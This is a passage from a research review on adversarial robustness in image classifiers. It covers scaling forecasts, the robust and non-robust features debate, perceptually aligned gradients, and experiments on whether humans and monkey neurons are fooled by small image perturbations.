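The theorem and the experiments are compatible because the theorem concerns the best possible classifier, while the experiments concern networks produced by training. The averaging argument works for photographs too. A classifier for 400×400 images could average them down to 64×64 and apply the more robust small-image network. An attacker would then need roughly as large a mean squared change as to fool the small-image network directly. A classifier this robust therefore exists for 400×400 images, but training at that size did not find one.

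One likely reason is that averaging throws away fine detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks for small images were typically less accurate on unaltered images, so fine detail helps with ordinary accuracy. It may also be easier to disturb. The fall was steepest for ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which image generator made a picture and the clues are probably faint. Enlarged digits contain no fine detail, so a network loses nothing by averaging.

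The shortage of examples could also contribute. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows with √d, but the number of training images stayed the same while √d grew 6.25-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### How far has training got?

Bunzel lists the highest scores on RobustBench as of July 2026. On CIFAR-10, the best network classifies 75.28% of images correctly under the standard attacks, which use perturbations of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, the best score is 62.12%, with smaller perturbations of up to 4/255. Both networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. RobustBench's own CIFAR-10 ranking puts the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, at 73.7%, perhaps because it also counts stronger attacks on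 particular networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to forecast how far more computation could raise such scores. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as networks and datasets grow, but E does not. In the full version, B and E depend on the quality of the generated images.

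Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The study's best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The three human raters averaged about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network, some 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that the ceiling comes from attacks that spoil the image, not from a limit on networks.

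The agreement between the two figures could be a coincidence. The human study was small, and the attacks targeted only one network; a more robust network would lead attackers to different images. Spoiled images also explain only part of the current shortfall. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network scored 79.5% and people scored about 96.5%.

Robustness to other kinds of image change also improves slowly with scale. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against visible masks, image corruptions and style changes. On average, ten times more data lowered the success rate of these attacks by about 3 points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13. These attacks do not search for the worst change within a small size limit,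 so the results do not test the forecast for CIFAR-10.

The forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90% has held up so far, but only because no one on the leaderboard has seriously tested it. Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024. The higher score of 75.28% is still far below the predicted ceiling, and it came from adjusting a trained network rather than from the much larger training runs that could test the forecast.

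## Do robust networks learn features that people recognise?

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a toy model in which this drop in accuracy is unavoidable, because the features that give the highest accuracy are also the easiest to disturb. They also noticed that real networks trained this way seemed to rely on features that people can see.

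### One reliable feature and many faint ones

Each input in the toy model belongs to class +1 or class −1 and consists of one reliable number and d faint ones. The reliable number equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each faint number is drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η for class +1 or −η for class −1, where η can be as small as 3/√d.

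With 10,000 faint numbers, η is 0.03, and a single faint number has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of the 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that averages the faint numbers is therefore more accurate than one that uses the reliable number.

Suppose an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.06. For class +1, the average of the faint numbers typically falls from 0.03 to −0.03, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift moves the reliable number from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only its sign is still right 95% of the time. The most accurate classifier possible weights all the numbers by how informative they are. It is right on 99.95% of ordinary inputs and about 0.6% of attacked ones.

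Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier for this task with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the reliable number and the faint ones indicate different classes. On ordinary inputs, they conflict about 5% of the time, and the faint numbers are then nearly always right. Under attack, they conflict about 95% of the time, and the reliable number is then right. Because the classifier can't distinguish these cases, following the reliable number in some of the conflicts gains it at most 95/5, or 19, percentage points of robust accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy it loses.

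This trade-off holds even for a classifier built from the exact data distribution, so more training data would not remove it. But it depends on the two classes overlapping, and Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that classes of photographs may not overlap.

Whether the attack counts as a success also depends on whose labels we use. The attack makes the faint numbers look typical of the other class, so someone who could perceive all the numbers would have good reason to change the label. Someone who could perceive only the reliable number would say that the input hadn't changed.

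### Training on a robust network's features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographs contain faint but predictive patterns of this kind by trying to separate them from the patterns that people see. They treat a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled so that the numbers average zero. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attack can remove or reverse that correlation.

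Ilyas and colleagues then built a "robust dataset" from the CIFAR-10 training images. For each original image, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps to make an adversarially trained network produce nearly the same numbers in its last internal layer for both images. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Because they had chosen the starting image without regard to that label, the main patterns linked to the label should be the ones the robust network uses.

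They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they built a second dataset by the same method, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table shows accuracy on the original test images.

| Training images and method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
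| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control dataset, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training with the same method on different images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4% to 48%, so the training method is not the only cause of fragility. Adversarial training on the original images did better, reaching 82%.

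### Learning from labels that look wrong

The paper's best-known experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label. They then replaced the image's true label with that wrong one. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "frog", though nothing a person could see in it would support that label.

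They made two versions. In the random-label version, they chose each new label at random. In the shifted-label version, they changed every label to the next class on the list, so all dogs were labelled "frog" and all cats "deer". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with their true labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes.

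| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on nine equally common classes. The shifted-label result is more striking because the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that learned what dogs look like from these images would label a new dog "frog". On CIFAR-10, the network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the faint changes than from the visible content.

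When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to compute the changes, the result reversed. The new network gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. Small changes computed with a robust network evidently contain few patterns that another network can use to classify photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that predict the labels but that people don't use. This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both are likely to learn the same patterns. To test this, they trained five network designs on the shifted-label images made with one network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for that network.

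On this account, an ordinary network lacks feature match because it labels a photograph "dog" partly from patterns that people can't recognise. An explanation that shows only recognisable features, such as ears and fur, would leave out part of what the network uses.

### Are the patterns real features?

Gabriel Goh objected that the new network in the random-label experiment may be learning from weak traces of robust features. Suppose a visible, robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels are unrelated to this feature at first, but the attack may shift it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. This creates a weak correlation between the feature and the labels, which the new network can learn.

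To measure this effect, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only ten features known to be robust. After training on the random-label version, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real test images, so robust features explain part of that result. The total accuracy for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Goh instead uses 88%, the Restricted ImageNet score, so robust features could explain a larger share of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. On the shifted-label version, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so Goh found no sign that robust features had helped.

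In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also questioned the definition. Adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust feature such as furriness would create a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though all of its usefulness comes from the furriness. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that their results rule it out as the explanation. They argue that an attack would alter only the useless part of such a feature, so a network trained on the shifted labels would link furriness to the wrong class and fail on real photographs.

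Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other attacks exploit no useful pattern. Nakkiran computed changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the true label. These changes fooled their target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7%. The standard attack, with the same ℓ2 budget of 2.5, fooled a new network 82.5% of the time.

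Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both attacks. Networks trained on images from the standard attack labelled 33.2% of real test images correctly. Networks trained on images from the new attack labelled 2.8% correctly and gave the shifted label to 70.8%, so they had learned nothing about real photographs from the changes that attack made.

Nakkiran also built a task without any non-robust features, in which a network must tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a network on 10,000 images. The network was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. Memorising the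 wrong labels had made its output change steeply with its input, which is the effect that Bubeck and Sellke's theorem describes.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing errors such as overfitting would not eliminate these examples, because accurate networks would still rely on fragile patterns. They also saw Nakkiran's results as support for their account of why attacks transfer, because the changes that new networks learned nothing from also failed to fool them.

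Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new networks had merely copied the network used to make the attacks. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they did mean the new networks had copied its features, and that the copied features could not predict the labels of real photographs unless the original features did.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a later objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, where they tested whether the patterns are useful for other kinds of learning. They made robust and non-robust datasets with the method that Ilyas and colleagues had used for their robust and control datasets. They then trained networks on these datasets with self-supervised learning, which doesn't use labels. One self-supervised method teaches a network to match different views of the same image, and another teaches it to remove noise. Finally, they trained a simple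 classifier on the features each network had learned, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy they got using natural images.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, networks trained to match views of the robust images reached 78% of the accuracy they reached with natural images, compared with 7% for the non-robust images. For networks trained to remove noise, the figures were 86% and 14%. The non-robust images did much better with ordinary training on labels, at 65%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

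This suggests that the patterns carry little information about an image apart from its label. It is consistent with the shifted-label experiment, in which the patterns predicted the labels of new photographs. Li and colleagues also found that self-supervised networks trained on the robust images had little robustness to strong attacks, so robust-looking training data don't reliably produce a robust network.

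*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real aspects of the world, and suggests that people may miss them because our eyesight is too coarse or because we can't take in patterns spread over a whole image. If so, a network that uses them is not wrong about the photographs, but its concept still differs from ours. Another explanation is superposition, in which a network can have the same features as people and still misread them.

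### Pictures drawn by a classifier

If adversarial training stops a network from using fragile patterns, the patterns it still uses should be easier to see. We can look for them in the gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise the score of a class. Tsipras and colleagues plotted gradients of the loss as images. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones.

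We can also change an image repeatedly in the direction of the gradient. With an ordinary network, this produces a grainy version of the original. With a robust network, the image starts to look like a different class. This property is called perceptually aligned gradients. The changes are much larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, for example, Tsipras and colleagues trained one network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 and then allowed changes of up to 4.7.

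In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) looked at the last internal layer, whose numbers the network uses to calculate its class scores. They started from one photograph and adjusted it until these numbers nearly matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. With an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the first photograph, so two pictures that look completely different could produce almost the same numbers. With a robust network, the result looked like the second photograph.

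This also worked when the second picture came from a class that the robust network had never been trained on, so the features were not limited to the training labels. The result did not follow directly from the network's resistance to tiny changes, because the image had to change by much more than the training budget before the network's internal numbers for it closely matched those for the second picture.

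A single robust classifier can generate pictures. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues started from blurry random images with roughly the colours and layout of a class, and changed them to raise the classifier's score for that class. They used the same procedure to fill in missing parts of photographs, turn sketches into realistic images and change horses into zebras.

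Santurkar and colleagues measured image quality with the Inception Score, which is higher when images are varied and another classifier recognises them with confidence. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. The pictures did much worse than BigGAN's on a statistical comparison with real images, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score overstates the quality of their pictures because these are in effect adversarial examples, which can also make the scoring classifier overconfident.

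The property doesn't depend on adversarial training. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) tested randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's scores over them. This averaging guarantees that the predicted class stays the same for any change to the image within a certain ℓ2 distance. The network was trained on noisy images rather than adversarial ones, and changing an image along its averaged gradients again produced pictures that looked like the chosen class.

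The pictures often made little sense as a whole. A "solar dish", for instance, consisted of several overlapping dishes. The method tended to produce one clear object with more noise, and parts of the object scattered across the image with less.

### Why would robustness make gradients recognisable?

Ilyas and colleagues give a partial answer for two classes that follow bell curves. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. Adversarial training acts as if the variance s were larger:

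s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

Here 1/λ grows with the perturbation budget, and the formula holds for budgets that are not too large. To see its effect, take the earlier example of two classes that are far apart in a wide direction, with a variance of 1, and close together in a narrow one, with a variance of one in a million. With 1/λ set to 0.01, the formula gives:

| | Wide direction | Narrow direction |
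|---|---|---|
| Half the difference between class averages | 3 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary weight | 3 | 10,000 |
| Weight after adversarial training | 2.9 | 1.0 |

For this simple classifier, the weights are also the gradient. After ordinary training, the gradient points almost entirely in the narrow direction, where the classes hardly differ, so following it would not make an input look like the other class. After adversarial training, it points mostly in the wide direction, towards the other class's average. The smallest change that flips the answer for a typical input also grows, from about 0.011 to about 2.8.

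If robustness makes gradients recognisable, does training for recognisable gradients make a network robust? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a penalty to ordinary training:

λ × the sum over classes t of [1 − cos(gradient of the score for t, g(x, t))]

Here, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and g(x, t) is a direction that should make image x look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points exactly in the direction of g. The simplest version of g pointed from x to an arbitrary training image of class t. Another pointed to the average image of the class. The most elaborate took its directions from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The network never trained on attacked images.

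| Training method (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10) | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
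| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-model version reached 66% robust accuracy, compared with 46% for adversarial training at the same ℓ2 budget. Raising λ made the gradients more recognisable and the networks more robust. Adding the penalty to adversarial training also improved robustness by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points.

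These results show that the link works in both directions, but they don't show that human-like perception makes the networks robust. Aiming every gradient for a class at one arbitrary photograph gave 47% robust accuracy, although that photograph contains very little of what people know about the class. Perhaps the gradient only needs to look roughly like a difference between two real images.

### Robustness away from the data

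*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) turned this idea into a general explanation. It assumes that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible images. Small movements along the surface turn one natural image into another, while movements off it add patterns, such as static, that natural images don't contain.

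At any image, we can split the gradient into a part along the surface, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. If we add weak random noise with standard deviation σ to the image, the mean squared change in the class score is about

σ² × (|g_on|² + |g_off|²)

Noise that only moves the image off the surface changes the score by σ² × |g_off|². So the network is relatively insensitive to such noise exactly when little of its gradient points off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues call this insensitivity off-manifold robustness and prove the equivalence for very weak noise.

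Without such robustness, most of the gradient would probably look like static. If the surface had 100 dimensions in a space of 3,072, a gradient in a random direction would have only about 3% of its squared length along the surface.

Robust training methods penalise sensitivity in every direction equally, so it isn't obvious why they should leave a network more sensitive along the surface than off it. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a network must be sensitive to some movements along the surface to tell cats from dogs, but sensitivity to movements off the surface doesn't help it classify natural images. Training can therefore remove the off-surface sensitivity without making the network less accurate on those images.

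They also expect an ideal classifier to ignore some of the variation among natural images. For example, if the background of an animal image has nothing to do with the label, only changes to the animal should affect the score. In a test with handwritten digits, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to each image. Compared with an ordinary network, a robust one was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit.

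To test the explanation on photographs, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three robust training methods, each at many strengths. They found three regimes:

- *Weak robustness*: the networks were accurate, but still sensitive to movements off the surface, and their gradients looked like noise.
- *Intermediate robustness*: the networks had become much less sensitive off the surface but not along it. They were still accurate, and their gradients were the most recognisable.
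- *Excessive robustness*: the networks also became insensitive along the surface. Accuracy fell steeply, and the gradients became less recognisable.

The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues has similar regimes. With a tiny budget, the best robust classifier can still use the faint numbers, but with a moderate one it should use only the reliable number. Once the budget exceeds 1, the attacker can reverse the reliable number too, and no useful feature is left. More robustness therefore doesn't always bring a classifier closer to human perception, because people respond to differences between real cats and real dogs that a classifier would have to ignore if the budget were large enough.

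Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. They also had to estimate the surface with another neural network. The study scored each gradient by its similarity to a diffusion model's output, using a measure based on AlexNet's internal activity, instead of asking people to judge the gradients. That measure usually agrees with human judgements of similarity, but the evidence for perceptual alignment is still indirect.

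### Recognisable features and category boundaries

Recognisable gradients are good evidence that robust networks rely less on invisible patterns. They appear with several training methods, and Engstrom and colleagues' results extend to classes outside the training data. But people wouldn't always use a feature they recognise to decide the label. Training with a small perturbation budget removes only features that a small change can disrupt. Grass behind a cow is easy to see and hard to erase, so a robust network can still use it as a shortcut.

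Santurkar and colleagues found that, with some robust networks trained to tell horses from zebras, altering a picture to raise the zebra score changed the background instead of the animal. Even the successful pictures mainly show that the network responds to stripes, colours and textures, not how much weight it gives them compared with overall shape.

Gradients give even less information about where a category ends. Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" when a weighted sum of its pixel values is above some threshold. The gradient of that sum is the list of weights, whatever the threshold is. For two classifiers with the same weights, following the gradient would therefore add the same cat features to any picture, even if one had such a low threshold that it labelled every picture a cat. The gradient shows which changes make an image more cat-like to the classifier, but not how cat-like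 an image must be to get the label.

Real robust networks show the same gap. The network that Santurkar and colleagues used to draw recognisable pictures of ImageNet's 1,000 classes labelled only 45% of photographs correctly. The classifier's high score for the overlapping solar dishes is a different kind of mismatch, because no one would take that arrangement for an ordinary solar dish.

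## Are people themselves robust, and what would that prove?

Human vision seems to show that a concept can have robust boundaries, which we can't learn from the features a robust network responds to. People still recognise a cat after faint changes to the picture, and Pal and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that the impossibility theorems apply to natural images. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that if the brain could resist a class of adversarial examples, this would be an "existence proof" that machines could have a similar defence.

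### From human vision to the theorems

The argument has four steps:

1. If natural images are spread out in a certain way, then for almost every image, any classifier changes its answer after some change of size ε.
2. A person who labels pictures on a screen is a classifier.
3. For a good share of natural images, no change of size ε alters the person's label.
4. Natural images are therefore not spread out in that way.

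The theorems treat a classifier only as a division of the cube into regions, so it makes no difference how the person learned to see. But the conclusion holds only for the budget at which the third step is true, and that step is a claim about every possible change, including those no one has tried.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, make the second step concrete. They imagine a person in a room with a monitor who gives each new picture one label or none, and a computer that stores the answer in case the picture returns. Their own theorem has no condition on how natural images are distributed, because it counts every possible picture. Suppose people would leave at least half of all possible pictures unlabelled because they look like static. For 224×224 colour images with 256 brightness levels, the theorem then implies that about 98%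 of the pictures people would label lie within an ℓ2 distance of 6 from one they would leave unlabelled.

This is compatible with stable labels for photographs, which are a tiny share of the pictures that people could label. Most of the others probably look almost like static, with just enough of a pattern to be recognisable. Dai and Gifford, for example, draw the outline of a parachute over static. The outline changes few pixels, but people see a parachute.

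The stored answers cause a problem if the person sometimes presses the wrong button. A 224×224 picture has about 300,000 neighbours that differ from it by one brightness step in one value. If the person slips once in a thousand answers, about 300 of these neighbours would get a wrong label, so no picture would be robust. A person's label therefore has to mean the answer that person would usually give, which experimenters estimate by averaging over many trials or many people.

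### Which definition can people fail?

If human labels are the truth, people never make mistakes. An attack on them therefore can't succeed under the error-set definition, and theorems that start from a classifier's errors, such as Dohmatob's, don't apply to them. The corrupted-instance definition compares a person's answer on the altered input with the true label of the original input, which is that person's own earlier answer. For people, this is the same as the prediction-change definition, so the only thing left to test is whether their answers change.

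A person may be right to change their answer when an image changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an ℓ2 length of only 19. Someone who answers "goldfinch" for the original and "pineapple" for the altered photograph has not been fooled.

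Tramèr and colleagues also altered handwritten digits to make people read them as different digits. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, people gave a new label to 21% of the digits altered by a program and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. One network was mathematically proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the digits altered by hand at that limit, because it kept the original label when people did not.

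Another way to measure human error is to compare the answers of people who are rushed with the labels chosen by people who aren't. Elsayed and colleagues did this, so their experiment tests only vision under time pressure.

### A glimpse of an altered picture

Elsayed and colleagues computed changes to pictures that were designed to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. The changes shifted each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps, enough to be visible but generally not enough to alter the label a person would give with plenty of time.

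The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. They chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the computed change upside down before adding it to the picture, so that it was just as strong but no longer matched the image. People made more errors with the original change than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

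The change might have caused these errors only by covering up important details. In another part of the experiment, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane after the attack had pushed the picture towards "dog". They chose the attacker's label more than half the time for each of the three pairs of labels, so the change had some meaning for them.

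Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why unhurried people resist such changes. With more time, the brain can use feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and this may make people truly more robust. Or unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that can't be found with networks without such feedback.

### As much time as people want

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one experiment, they showed 389 people two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, side by side. They had altered one version to make networks classify it as, say, a cat, and the other to make networks classify it as a truck. In some blocks of trials they asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck.

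People chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time when the changes were at most two brightness steps. A network not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The human bias was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. People's choices also depended on the question they were asked, so they were not simply picking the sharper picture.

If each choice depends on a real difference between the pictures plus random noise that follows a bell curve, a figure of 52% means that the difference is only about a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. It doesn't mean that 2% of the pictures fooled people. People also made relatively few errors when they had to classify single altered pictures, even with changes of 16 steps. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), a talk by a member of the team, describes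 the effect as a bias of 2 to 3% and as a reason to worry about AI systems that manipulate people. That worry applies even if nobody mistakes an omelette for a cat, which is the kind of error that a failure of robustness in the theorems' sense requires.

Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a network would give an adversarial image, even one that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and that people seemed to make educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' comparison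 of two versions of one photograph is less open to this objection, but it measures a much weaker effect than a change of label.

### Attacks designed with robust networks

The strongest evidence against human robustness comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). Gaziv and colleagues computed changes to pictures using adversarially trained networks, whose gradients look meaningful to people. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine labels, such as "dog", "bird" or "crab".

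With an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the attack aimed for a particular label, people chose it about 60% of the time, against 11% expected by chance. People were almost unaffected by changes computed with an ordinary network, or by blending in part of a real photograph of the target class within the same budget. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on a very brief glimpse.

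A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, and people tolerate random noise of length 30. But the budget is larger than the change that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, a change of length 30 alters each value by about 20 brightness steps, while the usual ImageNet budget for attacks on networks is 4 steps. Many of the altered pictures therefore contain visible parts of the new animal. The experiment shows that people's labels are unstable at this budget, but it doesn't show that people are wrong to change them.

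Some of the results are hard to interpret because participants had to choose one of nine animals and could not say that they saw none of them. When the attack started from static instead of a photograph, people chose the target label 70% of the time, although the pictures for some classes often looked unconvincing.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network, which they had not used to design the changes. A change typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as it disrupted this network. People are therefore much closer in robustness to this network than to ordinary networks.

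### Sensitive neurons behind stable labels

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the brain's robustness more directly. They recorded the activity of a few neurons at each of 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They fitted a robust network to the recordings and used it to compute changes to pictures that should alter each site's activity. They then showed the monkey the altered pictures and refitted the network with the new responses, repeating this process over six days.

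Relative to how much its activity normally varied between photographs, a typical site was about ten times less sensitive than a unit in an ordinary network but slightly more sensitive than a unit in an adversarially trained one. The sites' true sensitivity may be higher, because the fitted network modeled them imperfectly.

Some sites respond strongly to certain kinds of object and weakly to others. On average, changing a picture from a site's least preferred class by an ℓ2 length of about 4 was enough to raise the response to the level for its most preferred class. A change of length 10 raised it well above that level. The changed pictures usually didn't look like the most preferred class at all.

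When Guo and colleagues asked people to compare original and altered pictures, people detected a change of length 1 only 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Yet changes of that size measurably affected the monkey's neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest that either object recognition is less robust than it seems, or later processing corrects for the disturbance by combining signals from many neurons.

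In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues extended the method to groups of about ten sites in three monkeys. They chose a pattern of activity in advance and altered photographs to produce it. On average, the activity moved in the intended direction by 2.7 times its normal standard deviation, while unintended changes were much smaller. The altered photographs looked nearly the same as the originals. The researchers suggest that many states of this brain area may correspond to one percept, which would explain how labels stay stable when neural activity changes. They didn't test what the monkeys perceived, and they controlled about ten sites in an area with roughly ten million neurons.

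Later work also finds that robust networks are more useful for studying the brain. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) tests models fitted to human brain scans, using adversarial changes too faint for people to notice in pilot tests. That paper doesn't settle how real brain areas would respond. Reznik and colleagues warn that attacks can carry over between a network and a brain that only partly correspond, so a shared weakness doesn't show that they have the same category boundaries. They test the boundaries with controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models confidently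 disagree about them.

### How much weight can the human case bear?

Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so every attack on people uses changes designed with a model. Attacks designed on one network can fail almost completely on another. An attack Nakkiran designed, for example, rarely fooled a newly trained network, although that network was easy to fool in other ways. Someone who had only that attack would have wrongly judged the new network robust, and we could make the same mistake about people if we judge them by attacks that failed.

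The measured robustness of brains has already fallen as the models used to test it improved. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the smallest image changes affected the monkey's neurons 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second, only because the fitted network had become more accurate. The remaining difference between people and robust networks in the nine-way test may reflect either real human robustness or flaws in the network used to design the image changes.

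Even the successful attacks affect people less than they affect ordinary networks. A change within the usual budget can make an ordinary network confidently mislabel almost any photograph. In people, changes of two brightness steps produce a slight preference between two versions of an omelette picture. Some changes within the usual CIFAR-10 budget did alter the labels given by Bartoldson and colleagues' raters, but only for a small part of the test set.

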